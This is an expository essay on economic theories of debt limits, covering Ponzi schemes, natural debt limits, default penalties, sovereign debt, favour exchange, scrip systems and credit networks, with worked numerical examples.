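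A mechanism with a finite limit on payments may come close to the best one, even where the best one has no limit. *The fiscal limits of efficient trade* (2026) considers buyers and sellers whose trades need an outside subsidy to be efficient. If their possible values are spread out evenly enough, the smallest subsidy that is always sufficient falls towards the level needed under unlimited liability as the cap on charges rises. *Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity* (2026) describes a designer who uses people's uncertainty about the payment rule to make payments balance exactly without changing their incentives. As that uncertainty approaches zero, however, the payments she needs eventually exceed any fixed limit.

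## How much debt can an agent be certain to repay?

Clara could outbid David for the bicycle with a 20-dollar loan if she had later income to repay it. In a model with no last date, she might never have to use that income. Suppose she borrows 1 dollar at 5% interest, borrows 1.05 dollars a year later to pay it off, and continues this way every year. At an interest rate of *r*, she owes (1 + *r*)ᵗ dollars after *t* years. At 5%, that is about 132 dollars after a century and 39 billion after five centuries. The debt is finite at every date, and Clara repays each loan on time.

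This is a Ponzi scheme in the economist's sense. *A Model of Charles Ponzi* (Barlevy and Xavier, 2025) studies the fraudulent kind, in which someone who may be an impostor offers savers a better return than they can earn themselves. Clara doesn't have to deceive her lenders. They may know exactly what she is doing, as long as each expects the next one to lend.

Mukoyama (2021), in *Constraints in the Consumption-Saving Problem*, explains why a modeller has to forbid such schemes. If the model has a last date, the consumer is not allowed to end in debt, and this limits what she can borrow earlier. Without a last date, she can improve any plan by borrowing another dollar today and rolling the debt over for ever, so she has no best plan. The expected-money maximiser with unlimited credit also had no best stake. But Clara's scheme involves no gambling, and unlike the doubling gambler, she never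 clears her debt.

### The natural debt limit

Suppose Clara earns 10,000 dollars every year and the interest rate is 5%. If she owes 200,000 dollars, the interest takes her whole income and the debt stays the same. If she owes 201,000, the interest is 10,050 dollars, so she falls 50 dollars short even if she spends nothing on herself. The excess over 200,000 then grows by at least 5% a year for ever. If she owes 199,000, she can repay 50 dollars in the first year and clear the debt in 109 years.

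Her *natural debt limit* is therefore 10,000/0.05 = 200,000 dollars, her yearly income divided by the interest rate. It equals the present value of her future income, which is the sum that would produce the same payments if she invested it today:

10,000/1.05 + 10,000/1.05² + 10,000/1.05³ + … = 200,000.

The present value also gives the limit when income changes over time. If she will earn 10,000 dollars a year for 40 years and then nothing, she can owe at most about 171,600 dollars now and 124,600 dollars in 20 years. If her income starts at 10,000 dollars next year and grows by 3% a year forever, the limit is 10,000/(0.05 − 0.03) = 500,000 dollars.

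A borrower below this limit can have negative net wealth and still pay every bill. If Clara owns nothing and owes 150,000 dollars, she needs 7,500 dollars a year to pay the interest. Hugonnier and Prieto describe arbitrageurs with negative wealth in their model as "balance-sheet insolvent but not cash-flow insolvent".

When income is uncertain, the natural debt limit depends on the lowest possible income. Its best-known use is in the model from *Uninsured Idiosyncratic Risk and Aggregate Saving* (Aiyagari, 1993), where many people have uncertain earnings that they can't insure. According to the university teaching notes *Notes on Aiyagari (1994)*, a person in this model can owe at most the lowest possible wage income divided by the interest rate, or a limit *b* that the modeller chooses, whichever is smaller.

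Suppose Clara earns 10,000 dollars in a bad year and 50,000 in a good one, with equal probability. At 5 percent interest, her average income of 30,000 dollars would pay the interest on a debt of 600,000. But every year might be a bad one, so her natural debt limit is still 200,000, the largest debt on which she could pay the interest with 10,000 a year.

### Very unlikely disasters

The probability of the worst case doesn't affect the limit, which leads to odd results. If Clara owes 201,000 dollars and uses all her income to pay it off, one good year in the first 75 will bring the debt below 200,000, and she can then certainly repay it. The chance of 75 bad years in a row is less than 1 in 10 billion trillion, but the rule still forbids the debt.

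If an agent's income could stay at zero for ever, she can't be certain to repay any debt. Suppose a consultant earns 50,000 dollars a year, except that each year she has an independent 1% chance of earning nothing. At 5% interest, a debt of 1,000 dollars would take at least 142 years without income to pass a million dollars, beyond which even 50,000 a year would not cover the interest. The chance that she earns nothing in each of the next 142 years is 1 in 10²⁸⁴. She still can't borrow anything under a rule that requires certain repayment.

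An unemployment benefit of 2,000 dollars in each year without work would raise her average income by only 20 dollars a year but her debt limit from zero to 40,000 dollars.

The natural limit is so strict because the borrower can't move income from good years to bad ones. If Clara could buy fair insurance, she would pay 20,000 dollars in each good year and receive 20,000 in each bad one. She would then have 30,000 every year and could safely owe 600,000. People can make such trades in complete markets, so the traders in Blume and colleagues' economy could owe the full market value of their future income.

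A modeller who finds the natural limit too generous can choose a lower one, like Aiyagari's *b*. This is necessary when interest rates are very low. At 1%, Clara could owe a million dollars, and at 0% an income of $10,000 a year would eventually repay any debt, so there would be no natural limit. But the choice of *b* is arbitrary, and a low value forbids loans that people could easily repay. Mukoyama objects to a ban on all borrowing because anyone who will have some income later can repay a small enough loan.

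When the natural limit is too strict, the modeller can allow a small chance of default. The consultant could promise to repay 50,000 dollars next year if she has work, which is 99% likely. The average repayment is then 49,500 dollars, and a lender who wants an average return of 5% would lend her about 47,100. Accepting a 1% chance of default raises her limit from nothing to almost a year's income. The modeller then has to include default in the model and explain why she repays when she has work.

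### Conditions on debt in the distant future

A modeller can also rule out Ponzi schemes without setting a debt limit for each date. Requiring debt to shrink to zero in the long run would be too strict because, as Mukoyama points out, someone with a steady income can borrow a little every year forever, repaying each loan from the next year's wages.

This harmless debt differs from a Ponzi scheme in the present value of what the borrower will owe. At 5% interest, a debt of 5,000 dollars in 100 years has a present value of 38 dollars, and for later dates it approaches zero. The dollar that Clara keeps rolling over grows at the interest rate, so its present value is always 1 dollar. The usual *no-Ponzi condition* therefore requires the present value of debt to approach zero as the date gets later. Azizi, Canry and colleagues (2012), in *Are No-Ponzi Game and Transversality Conditions Relevant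 for Public Debt?*, state this condition for governments as a rule that public debt must grow more slowly than the real interest rate.

Mukoyama proves that when income is certain, this condition allows exactly the same plans as the natural debt limit. For example, Clara earns 10,000 dollars a year, so at 5% interest her natural debt limit is 200,000 dollars. If she never owes more than that, the present value of her debt approaches zero. If she ever owes 201,000 dollars, then *t* years later she owes at least 200,000 + 1,000 × 1.05ᵗ dollars. The present value of the second term never falls, so the present value of her debt cannot approach zero.

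Her debt cannot grow by 3% a year for ever, even though this is slower than the interest rate, as the no-Ponzi condition requires. To hold the growth to 3%, she has to pay 2% of the debt each year out of her own income. Once she owes more than 500,000 dollars, this payment is more than the 10,000 she earns. A government could let its debt grow by 3% a year for ever if its tax revenue grew at the same rate.

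Uncertainty makes the condition harder to state. Magill and Quinzii (1993), in *Equilibrium with Incomplete Markets over an Infinite Horizon*, show that when people can't insure against everything, the condition must hold from every date and after every possible event, not just on average from today. Suppose Clara plans to leave some savings unspent for ever if a coin lands heads and to run a Ponzi scheme if it lands tails. The savings and the debt may cancel out on average. But once the coin lands heads, she has no reason to leave the savings unspent, so she would not keep to the plan.

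Present values also become ambiguous. Suppose the only asset is a riskless bond that pays 5%. A claim that pays 21 dollars if it rains next year could then be worth any amount between zero and 20 dollars without creating an arbitrage. Magill and Quinzii let each person use her own valuation, but they concede in their survey *Incomplete Markets* (2023) that it is difficult to see how lenders could enforce this.

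The survey describes two other rules. Hernandez and Santos (1996) limit a person's debt to the lowest present value of her future income that is consistent with market prices. If Clara earns either 10,000 or 50,000 dollars a year and can trade only the bond, this value is 200,000 dollars, which is her natural debt limit. Hernandez and Santos show that the lowest present value is also the most a person can be sure of repaying in a finite time. In *Debt Constraints and Equilibrium in Infinite Horizon Economies with Incomplete Markets*, Levine and Zame (1996) impose repayment in finite time without referring to the present value of income.

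The simplest rule is a fixed limit *M* on everyone's debts. In 1993, Magill and Quinzii worried that such a limit might restrict the economy more than the missing insurance already does. Their *Infinite Horizon Incomplete Markets* (1994) shows that it need not. They assume that people's impatience never falls below some positive minimum, as when someone always values next year's utility at 96% of this year's. A model with suitable debt limits then has the same equilibria as one with the present-value condition.

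Impatient people eventually spend their wealth instead of letting it grow for ever, so there is a ceiling on what each of them owns. Every loan is an asset for the lender, so debts have a ceiling too. If the modeller sets *M* above that ceiling, nobody reaches *M* in equilibrium, but the limit still prevents people from planning Ponzi schemes. The survey recommends this kind of limit because lenders can easily check it, and reports that the rules of Hernandez and Santos and of Levine and Zame lead to the same equilibria under the same assumption.

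If the limit *M* is lower, say 100,000 dollars, and Clara wants to borrow 150,000 after several bad years, she has to borrow less, and the limit may also change interest rates for everyone else. The theorem therefore supports a limit only if it is large enough that nobody reaches it.

### Collateral and harsh penalties

Lenders who demand collateral may not need any of these rules. In 2002, Araujo, Páscoa and Torres-Martínez showed that collateral rules out Ponzi schemes if borrowers who default lose only the collateral. Páscoa and Seghir (2006) explain the argument in *Harsh Default Penalties Lead to Ponzi Schemes* and show how it can fail.

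Suppose a house costs 100,000 dollars and loses a tenth of its value each year. A buyer who borrows against it won't repay more than 90,000 dollars next year, because she would do better to hand over the house. A lender who wants 5% interest will therefore lend at most about 85,700, and the buyer has to pay the other 14,300 herself. A year later she owes 90,000 but can borrow only about 77,100 against the same house. She therefore can't roll over the whole debt, and must pay the difference of 12,900 out of her own money or give up the house.

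More generally, someone who buys collateral with a loan can't lose anything the following year, since she can always surrender the collateral instead of repaying. If the loan exceeded the collateral's price, she would have money left over today and no loss later, which is an arbitrage. In equilibrium, loans therefore never exceed the price of their collateral, even if nobody sets a debt limit or knows the borrower's income.

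This argument depends on the borrower's freedom to walk away. Suppose default also brings disgrace, and she dreads it so much that she always pays in full. Lenders might then accept a 10,000-dollar car as collateral for a loan of 100,000. She buys the car and spends the remaining 90,000. A year later she owes 105,000 dollars and has a car worth 9,000, so she needs another 96,000 to repay the loan. She borrows 106,667 and spends 10,667 on the collateral the lender requires, which leaves the 96,000 she needs. If she does this every year, her debt grows by 6.7% a year and she never pays anything from her own income.

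The limited supply of durable goods, such as cars, limits a borrower's debt if the collateral she needs grows as fast as the debt. Páscoa and Seghir point out that this supply limits how many loans people can take out at any date, but not how much they can borrow on each unit of collateral. In one of their examples, the collateral required per loan shrinks towards zero over time, while the promised repayment does not.

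In the same example, borrowers may still default, but they repay more than the collateral is worth to reduce the penalty. This is enough to make loans larger than the cost of the collateral, and so to make a Ponzi scheme possible. Páscoa and Seghir prove that the economy has an equilibrium if the penalties are milder. Their condition is that, for each person, any date is followed by a later one at which the penalty for repaying no more than the collateral is worth hurts less than losing that later date's income.

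A modeller who adds harsh penalties to collateral may therefore need an explicit debt limit as well.

### Rolling over debt for ever

Magill and Quinzii argued in 1993 that lenders' interests rule out Ponzi schemes. An impatient lender won't let her loans grow so fast that they keep their present value forever, because she would be giving up consumption for nothing. If borrowers know this, they won't plan to borrow that way.

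The argument does not apply if new lenders keep arriving. O'Connell and Zeldes (1988), in *Rational Ponzi Games*, find that a government can pay all its interest and principal with new loans for ever only if there are infinitely many lenders. A worker can then lend to the government when she is young, get her money back with interest when she is old, and spend it all. The government pays her with money borrowed from the next generation. With a fixed group of lenders, some of them would have to hold the growing debt for ever. How long each lender lives doesn't matter, so assuming that people live for ever is not enough to rule out such schemes.

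The new lenders must also have enough money. Suppose a government owes $10 billion and lenders have $100 billion, which grows by 3% a year. At 2% interest, the debt falls from 10% of the lenders' funds to about 6% in 50 years, and the government can roll it over for ever. At 5%, the debt rises to about 26% of their funds in the same period, and after 120 years it exceeds everything they have. Kocherlakota (2022), in *Infinite Debt Rollover in Stochastic Economies*, shows that when both rates are constant, endless rollover is possible if and only if the lenders' funds grow at a rate no lower than the interest rate.

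The growth of the borrower's own income is irrelevant, because the borrower never uses it to repay. O'Connell and Zeldes draw the same conclusion about international debt, where the growth of the lenders' economy matters instead. A country that isn't growing could in principle roll over its debts forever if it borrowed from a growing one.

Uncertain growth makes it harder to know when rollover will work. Suppose the interest rate is 2%, and lenders' funds either grow by 8% or shrink by 2% each year, with equal probability. The funds grow by 3% on average, which is more than the interest rate. But if the government already owes half of what the lenders have, there is a chance of about 1 in 200 that a series of bad years will one day push its debt above their total funds. It would then have to repay some of the debt from taxes or default.

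Comparing the interest rate with average growth is therefore not a reliable test of whether debt can be rolled over. Blanchard and Weil (1992), in *Dynamic Efficiency, the Riskless Rate, and Debt Ponzi Games Under Uncertainty*, find that rollover may be impossible even if one-year bonds pay less than the growth rate, and possible even if they pay more. The result depends on whether public debt provides insurance between generations.

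Kocherlakota proposes a different comparison when interest rates are uncertain, using the yield on extremely long bonds as the interest rate. A government that rolls over a debt for 30 years and then repays it has in effect sold a 30-year bond that makes a single payment at the end. Rolling over the debt for ever is like selling such a bond with no final date.

This yield can be much lower than the average short-term rate. In Kocherlakota's example, the rate is 0% this year, then is equally likely to stay there or jump permanently to 10%. An investor who wants an average of 1,000 dollars 30 years after that needs 528 dollars now, compared with 231 at a steady 5%. The bond's yield is only 2.1% a year, because the cases in which rates stay low account for most of its price. Over 3,000 years the yield would be almost zero. Uncertain and persistent interest rates therefore make it easier to roll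 over debt forever than the average rate suggests.

However, Kocherlakota finds that a government typically can't do this with riskless short-term debt. It has to issue debt whose value changes with interest rates, so that it owes less when rates are high. Lenders accept this risk when they buy the debt, but the amount they get back is no longer fixed.

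## How much debt will an agent repay if it can default?

A borrower below her natural debt limit can always repay, but she may be better off defaulting. The option to default also changes which risks she takes.

Suppose someone with 10 dollars can take a bet with an even chance of gaining 80 dollars or losing 100. If she has to pay her losses in full, she ends up with 90 dollars or owes 90, so the bet costs her 10 dollars on average. If limited liability lets her stop paying when her money runs out, she ends up with 90 dollars or nothing, an average of 45, so she gains 35 on average. If she cares only about her average wealth, a modeller who lets her net wealth fall to −90 will predict that she refuses the bet, and one who stops at zero will predict that she takes it. Her opponent bears the 45-dollar difference, because half the time she leaves 90 dollars of her debt to him unpaid.

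A richer person has less reason to take the bet. With *w* dollars, where *w* is less than 100, she gains 80 or loses *w*, so the bet is worth 40 − *w*/2. She takes it if she has less than 80 dollars and refuses it if she has more.

A Kelly bettor with 10 dollars refuses the bet if default would leave her with nothing, because she treats zero wealth as infinitely bad. But if the law lets a bankrupt person keep *k* dollars, the bet raises her expected log wealth whenever 90 × *k* is more than 10², so she takes it even if she can keep only 1.12 dollars.

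### Why lenders don't finance every bad bet

Demski's worry that easy debt would make everyone overspend makes sense for a borrower who doesn't expect to repay, but that borrower still has to find a lender.

Suppose she has to put down the 100-dollar stake in advance, so she needs a loan of 90. The bet returns 180 dollars or nothing. A lender who knows this expects to be repaid half the time, so to break even he must ask for 180 dollars, which is everything she has if she wins. She ends up with nothing either way, so she loses her own 10 dollars, the same as her average loss without limited liability. If lenders know a borrower's plans and charge enough to break even, she can't gain by passing her losses on to them.

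Charging more for the loan doesn't protect the lender if the borrower can change her plans after getting the money. Suppose she could also invest it safely and earn 5%. With an interest-free loan of 90 dollars, the safe investment would leave her with 15 dollars and the bet would leave her with 45 dollars on average, so she bets, and the lender loses 45 dollars on average.

He can prevent this by lending less. If he lends her *B* dollars, she ends up with 10.50 + 0.05*B* from the safe investment and an average of 9 + 0.40*B* from the bet. She prefers the safe investment only if *B* is at most 4.29 dollars, or about 43 cents for each dollar of her own. Charging interest makes the problem worse, because she always pays it if she invests safely but only half the time if she bets. At 4% interest, the largest loan that keeps her in the safe investment falls to 4.05 dollars. The lender should therefore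 refuse her a larger loan even if she offers to pay a little more interest.

So easy debt leads to reckless borrowing if lenders misjudge the borrower, or if someone else, such as a government, covers the lenders' losses. Otherwise, lenders have good reason to stop lending to her long before her debt grows without limit.

### What a defaulter loses

Even a borrower with plenty of income repays only if default would leave her worse off. Kehoe and Levine (1993), in *Debt-Constrained Asset Markets*, derive debt limits from this comparison. In their model, creditors can seize a defaulter's assets and shut her out of future trade in loans and insurance. She keeps some private income and can still buy and sell goods for immediate delivery. Everyone knows everyone else's circumstances, so nobody lends a borrower more than she would want to repay.

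*Liquidity Constrained Markets Versus Debt Constrained Markets* (Kehoe and Levine, 2001) applies the idea to people who take turns being rich and poor. Suppose two people with logarithmic utility earn 15 and 5 units of food, swap incomes every year, and can't store food. The best equal arrangement is for each to eat 10 units every year, so whoever earns 15 gives 5 to the other. If either refuses, they never trade again, and each lives on 15 and 5 in alternate years.

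Someone who refuses in a good year gains log 15 − log 10 at once, but loses log 10 − log 5 the next year. The same gain and loss then repeat every two years. If δ is the *discount factor*, the value she puts on next year's utility relative to this year's, she keeps sharing as long as

δ(log 10 − log 5) ≥ log 15 − log 10,

so δ must be at least log 1.5/log 2, or about 0.585. This is not very demanding. Two people who value next year's utility at 96% of this year's could share equally even if good and bad times each lasted 13 years, since 0.96¹³ is about 0.588.

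Less patient people can share only part of the difference. If δ is 0.5, the richer person will give up at most 3.49 units, leaving her with 11.51 and the other person with 8.49. If δ is one third or less, they can't share at all, because even the first bit of food given up in a good year is worth more to the giver than the same amount received in the next bad year.

They can share this way through loans. When δ is 0.5, each borrows 1.41 units in a bad year, then repays 2.08 and lends 1.41 in the good year that follows. The interest rate is 47%, well below the 100% they would pay if they shared equally. Kehoe and Levine explain that the rate has to be low because borrowers have reached their limit but lenders have not. A higher rate would make lenders want to lend more than borrowers can credibly promise to repay.

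At 47% interest, someone starting a good year has a natural debt limit of about 34 units, the present value of that year's income of 15 and all her later income. But she would default on any debt above 2.08.

Alvarez and Jermann (1996), in *Asset Pricing when Risk Sharing is Limited by Default*, generalise this boundary by giving each person a separate debt limit for every possible event. At each limit, she is exactly as well off repaying and continuing to trade as living on her own income for ever. They call such limits "not too tight", because any looser limit would lead to default and any tighter one would prevent loans that she would repay.

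More than one set of debt limits can satisfy this rule. Alvarez and Jermann show that permanent limits of zero for everyone also satisfy it. If nobody will lend to a person in future, she loses nothing by being shut out of the market, so she would default on any loan today.

A ban on borrowing can be much more restrictive than these limits. Kehoe and Levine compare them in an economy with durable capital, such as land. Suppose the two people also own land that yields 1 unit of food a year. If they can borrow, they can share equally when δ is at least 0.481, because a defaulter now loses her land as well. If they can't borrow, they have to save for bad years by buying land in good ones, and the land is valuable enough for equal sharing only if δ is at least 0.818.

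### A defaulter with a savings account

Shutting a defaulter out of all trade is a severe penalty, and Kehoe and Levine note that it requires a central authority to keep track of bankrupts. Real defaulters can usually still save. *Credit Rationing in Unsecured Debt Markets* (Martins-da-Rocha, Phan and Vailakis, 2024) points out that no law in the United States stops them from putting money in a bank.

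Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *Sovereign Debt*, show that foreign creditors won't lend to a small country if they can only punish default by refusing to lend to it again and it can still save abroad. Suppose the country borrows 100 million dollars in every bad year and repays 105 million in the good year that follows. If it defaults in a good year, it can deposit 100 million abroad, withdraw 105 million in the next bad year, and keep doing so. It then has 5 million more to spend every year than if it had kept borrowing and repaying. Creditors can foresee this, so they don't lend to it in the first place.

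The argument also works when bad years are unpredictable. After defaulting, the country can pay in advance for a contract that pays out when, say, the price of its main export falls. The country never owes the seller anything, so the seller doesn't have to trust it. Bulow and Rogoff prove that such contracts can replace any loans that depend only on the country's reputation. Suppose the country's debt never exceeds a tenth of the market value of its future income, and has now reached that level. The country can default, buy contracts that insure it at least as well as the loans did, and spend an extra tenth of its output in every later year. The proof assumes only that the country prefers more to less, so it holds whatever the country's attitude to risk.

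Creditors can still lend if they can punish the country directly, for example by disrupting its trade. The debt can't exceed the expected present value of the penalties. If sanctions would cost the country 2 billion dollars a year for ever, starting next year, the debt can be at most 40 billion dollars at 5% interest. Bulow and Rogoff add that even this limit may be too high, because countries can usually bargain with their creditors. If default would also damage a country's other relationships and start a trade war, the cost of that war sets the limit in the same way.

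The historical evidence also counts against permanent exclusion. Grossman and Van Huyck report in *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim* that states can usually borrow again soon after a default. Bulow and Rogoff cite research finding that poor countries' access to credit doesn't seem to depend on their repayment records, although these countries typically have to settle old defaults before getting new loans. They think a real defaulter can't switch to saving abroad because its creditors could seize the savings.

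The result is weaker if the country can't buy insurance against the same events that its loans covered. Bulow and Rogoff expect the gap to be small, because world markets let a country insure against many of its risks, such as changes in commodity prices. They leave open the case where the country knows things about its economy that foreign investors don't.

### When interest is low enough

The country gains 5 million dollars a year by defaulting because the interest rate is positive. At zero interest, repaying 100 million in good years and borrowing 100 million in bad ones would leave it with as much money as depositing and withdrawing the same amounts, so it would have no reason to default. If the interest rate were negative, it would prefer to keep borrowing.

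Hellwig and Lorenzoni (2009), in *Bubbles and Self-Enforcing Debt*, use this fact to show that people may repay even if the only penalty for default is losing the right to borrow. Bulow and Rogoff assume that their country is too small to affect the world interest rate and that its future income has a finite market value. In a steadily growing economy, the second assumption means that the interest rate is above the growth rate. But if fear of default ended all borrowing in a closed economy, savers would have nobody to lend to and the interest rate would fall.

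In the economy with incomes of 15 and 5, suppose δ is 0.5. If nobody trades, someone in a good year would lend a little food even if she got only two thirds of it back, an interest rate of −33%. At that rate, a borrower would willingly repay to keep her right to borrow, so lending can grow until the interest rate rises to zero. Each person then borrows 0.83 units in bad years, and repays 0.83 and lends another 0.83 in good years, so she consumes 13.33 in good years and 6.67 in bad ones. If she defaulted in a good year, she could save 1.67 units at zero interest and consume the same amounts.

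The table gives the most that the richer person will give up under each penalty. Equal sharing requires 5 units.

| Discount factor | Defaulter loses all trade | Defaulter loses only the right to borrow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 1.47 | 0.71 |
| 0.50 | 3.49 | 1.67 |
| 0.60 | 5.00 | 2.50 |
| 0.96 | 5.00 | 4.80 |

The right to save after default roughly halves what impatient people can share, but makes little difference to patient ones.

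*Bubbles and Private Liquidity* (Hellwig and Lorenzoni, 2003), an earlier version, allows for growth. The interest rate then only has to be at or below the growth rate. Suppose a credit line of 100 dollars grows by 3% a year and the interest rate is 2%. Someone who has borrowed the full 100 dollars owes 102 a year later, when she can borrow 103. She can repay the old loan with the new one and keep a dollar, and she would lose this yearly gain if she defaulted.

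This is the kind of Ponzi scheme that the no-Ponzi condition forbids. Hellwig and Lorenzoni prove that a person will want to default at some point if the present value of her debt shrinks to zero in the long run, as the condition requires, and the only penalty for default is losing the right to borrow. With this mild penalty, the no-Ponzi condition therefore rules out the only debts that people would willingly repay.

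Like other Ponzi schemes, these debts depend on what people expect. Hellwig and Lorenzoni describe economies in which lenders come to expect less credit in future. The right to borrow is then worth less, so people have less reason to repay and lenders cut credit further. The interest rate falls along with the amount of lending.

### Limits below the point of default

Lenders may lend less than borrowers would repay. Bethune, Hu and Rocheteau (2014), in *Dynamic Indeterminacy and Welfare in Credit Economies*, study buyers who get goods on credit and pay later. If default always means permanent exclusion and debt limits are as loose as possible, their basic model has only one steady state with credit. But if people can also punish lending above a customary limit, the model has infinitely many, along with cycles in which credit rises and falls. Debt limits then depend on convention as well as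 on borrowers' incentives, and more patient people can sustain a wider range of limits.

Tighter limits can even make people better off. If the buyers in this model trade in a competitive market and have little temptation to default, the best arrangement keeps debt below the level at which they would default in every period except the first. Lower limits reduce output and prices in later periods, so buyers gain more from each trade. This gives them more to lose by defaulting, so sellers can safely give them more credit at the start.

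Martins-da-Rocha and colleagues find a similar effect through interest rates when defaulters can save. Suppose a regulator announces that it will tighten debt limits in ten years. The interest rate in that year will be lower, so anyone who defaults before then will earn less on her savings. Default becomes less attractive, and lenders can offer more credit in the meantime. In their example, this extra credit can help people more than the tighter limits hurt them, so everyone gains. If defaulters lose all access to trade, a temporary change can't have this effect, because interest rates make no difference to someone who has defaulted.

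They also consider defaulters who lose part of their income as well as the right to borrow. The loosest limit that prevents default is then the present value of the lost income, as in Bulow and Rogoff's case with sanctions, plus whatever debt the borrower can roll over for ever, as in Hellwig and Lorenzoni's. With such income losses, the interest rate in their example is positive, but temporarily tighter limits can still make everyone better off.

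## How large an overdraft should a closed currency allow?

Two neighbours, Ella and Frank, walk each other's dogs and keep count. Each walk adds 1 to the walker's balance and subtracts 1 from the owner's, so the two balances always add to zero. This is a small *closed currency*, one that people can earn and spend only within a group. Ella and Frank have to choose a debt limit themselves, because no bank decides how far either of them may fall behind.

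Suppose neither may owe more than *N* walks, and each is equally likely to need the next one. Ella's balance then moves up or down by 1 each turn, unless the move would break the limit, in which case there is no walk and the balance stays put. Moves up and down are equally likely everywhere between the limits, so in the long run she spends the same share of turns at each of the 2*N* + 1 values from −*N* to *N*. A request fails if she needs a walk at −*N*, or if Frank needs one when she is at *N*. Each case has a probability of half of 1/(2*N* + 1), so together they make

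1/(2*N* + 1).

The neighbours turn down 33% of requests if *N* is 1, 9% if it is 5 and 5% if it is 10. Each refusal is a waste if the owner values the walk more than the walker minds doing it, so a higher limit seems better.

### Credits that nobody wants to earn

Suppose the owner gains 2 units of utility from a walk and the walker loses 1, and each neighbour values the next turn's utility at 98% of this turn's. Frank can always say he is busy, and Ella can't check. If *N* is 5 and Frank owes five walks, one more credit is worth 1.67 to him, because without it Ella will turn him down the next time he needs help. If she already owes him four walks, a fifth credit is worth only 0.90, because he has to use up the others before he needs it. That is less than the 1 he would lose by doing the walk, so he says he is busy.

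With these numbers, 3 is the highest limit at which both neighbours will help right up to the limit. The table gives the discount factor δ that other limits require.

| Debt limit *N* | Share of requests that fail | Lowest δ at which both keep helping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0.869 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.958 |
| 3 | 14% | 0.980 |
| 5 | 9% | 0.992 |
| 10 | 5% | 0.998 |

When receiving a favour adds twice as much utility as doing one takes away, the highest workable limit is roughly 0.47/√(1 − δ) − 0.25, rounded down, where δ is the value people place on next turn's utility relative to this turn's. To double the limit, 1 − δ must fall to about a quarter of its value. People who trade more often can sustain a higher limit because less time passes between turns. If they value next year's utility at 96% of this year's, they can sustain a limit of 2 with one request a year, 7 with one a month and 16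 with one a week.

Markus Möbius introduced this kind of one-for-one favour exchange in a 2001 model, and later theorists found better rules. In *Trading Favors*, Hauser and Hopenhayn (2008) study two players who can each hide their opportunities to help. The players do considerably better if the price of a favour can vary from one credit and if balances can grow or shrink with time. In the best arrangements, the relative price of favours falls as a player's entitlement to future favours rises. The player who is behind also becomes better off during periods without trade, so the other player in effect forgives part of the debt.

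*Trust, Reciprocity, and Favors in Cooperative Relationships* (Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell, 2013) also finds that letting the size of a favour owed shrink over time improves on simple favour exchange. Forgiving debt this way makes credit less worth earning, but it also brings people back from the overdraft limit, where half of all requests fail.

### Tokens for a larger group

In a larger group, people can use tokens instead of keeping count. Giving each member five tokens and no credit is the same as starting everyone at zero with a debt limit of five, because only the distance to the limit matters. A member of a large group can accumulate far more than ten tokens, which is the most anyone could hold in a group of two.

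Dandekar, Goel and colleagues (2010), in *Liquidity in Credit Networks*, calculate how often payments fail in such a system. Suppose *n* members share *C* tokens, any member is as likely to pay another as to be paid by them, and everyone accepts tokens. In the long run every possible division of the tokens is equally likely, and the payer has none in a fraction

(*n* − 1)/(*C* + *n* − 1)

of them. For two people with *N* tokens each, this is 1/(2*N* + 1) again. For 100 people, 17% of payments fail with five tokens each, 9% with ten and 5% with twenty. The larger group needs about twice as many tokens per head as the pair, because some of its members hold many more than they are about to spend.

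Under this formula, more tokens are always better, but it assumes that people never stop working for them. *Optimizing Scrip Systems* (Kash, Friedman and Halpern, 2007) drops that assumption. It finds that total welfare rises with the amount of scrip (artificial money that a group issues for its own use) until a "monetary crash", when scrip is worth so little that nobody will provide a service for it.

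A pair of neighbours can avoid such a crash. If Ella and Frank set their limit at ten, each can stop helping once he or she is three walks ahead of the other, and they carry on as if the limit were three. Frank still wants credits because he knows Ella will turn him down once he is three behind.

Members of a large group who see only tokens can't make their help depend on whether a customer is ahead or behind. Suppose everyone has ten tokens, and favours have the same value and cost as before. Even if a member were sure that all the others would keep working, she would benefit from earning tokens only until she had six. An eleventh would be worth about 0.82 to her, less than the 1 it costs to earn. Since everyone already has ten, nobody works and the tokens are useless.

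Kash and colleagues also look at members who don't respond to scrip in the usual way. A few altruists, who help for nothing, may raise welfare, but too many can cause a crash, since people who often get free help have little reason to earn scrip. Hoarders usually lower welfare, but they help prevent crashes by taking scrip out of use. In a longer version of the paper, Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2012) show that the ratio of money to members determines how well the system works, and that the best ratio is just below the one that causes a crash. A group that doubles in size therefore needs twice as much scrip.

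### Credit between people who know each other

A group can also do without common tokens. In a *credit network*, each member decides how much to trust each acquaintance. Suppose Wendy wants a service worth 3 credits from Uma, whom she has never met, and both know Victor. Wendy gives Victor an IOU for 3, and Victor gives Uma one of his own. The payment works if Victor trusts Wendy for at least 3 credits and Uma trusts Victor for at least 3. Afterwards, Wendy can accept up to 3 credits' worth of her own IOUs back from Victor, so the payment moves credit without reducing the total.

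This arrangement limits what a cheat can take from honest members to the amount they have agreed to lend him, so only those who trusted him lose anything. He can't take more by inventing a thousand false members who trust each other without limit.

Payments become less reliable as they pass through more links. Suppose people stand in a line and trade through their neighbours, and the credit lines between each pair of neighbours add up to 10, as they did for Ella and Frank with a limit of 5. A payment succeeds only if every link has credit left in the right direction, which happens with probability (10/11)^*k* for *k* links. Payments between neighbours therefore fail 9% of the time, compared with 61% for payments across ten links. With a common currency and the same total credit, 9% would fail at any distance.

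Networks with many links do nearly as well as a common currency. Dandekar and colleagues simulated random networks in which each person had ten partners on average and each pair of partners shared a single credit. About 22% of payments failed in one type of network and 25% in another, whether the network had dozens of people or hundreds. Their formula gives about 17% for a common currency with the same total credit. With 200 people and 25 partners each, fewer than 10% of payments failed, compared with about 7% for a common currency.

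Dandekar and colleagues take the credit lines as given and don't ask why people extend them or keep accepting IOUs. Their results therefore measure the benefit of more credit but not its drawbacks. *Trust and Social Collateral* (2008) partly explains the limits on credit. It defines trust as the most one person can borrow from another in a social network, and finds that this measure predicts informal borrowing in data from Peru. In its model, dense networks let people trade valuable things, while loose ones give better access to small favours such as information.

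### What a record can do that coins can't

Kocherlakota (1998), in *The Technological Role of Fiat Money*, asks what money is for if it is useless in itself. John has apples and wants bananas. Paul wants apples but has no bananas, so he buys John's apples with money, which John spends on George's bananas. We could also describe these trades as gifts, with John giving apples to Paul and George giving bananas to John because John had been generous. The money is only George's evidence of what John did. If everyone knew the history of all gifts, they could keep an imaginary balance for each person and make the same trades without money.

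Kocherlakota's *Money is Memory* (1996) proves that when people can't commit in advance, full knowledge of past dealings lets them achieve anything they could achieve with money, though the reverse is not always true.

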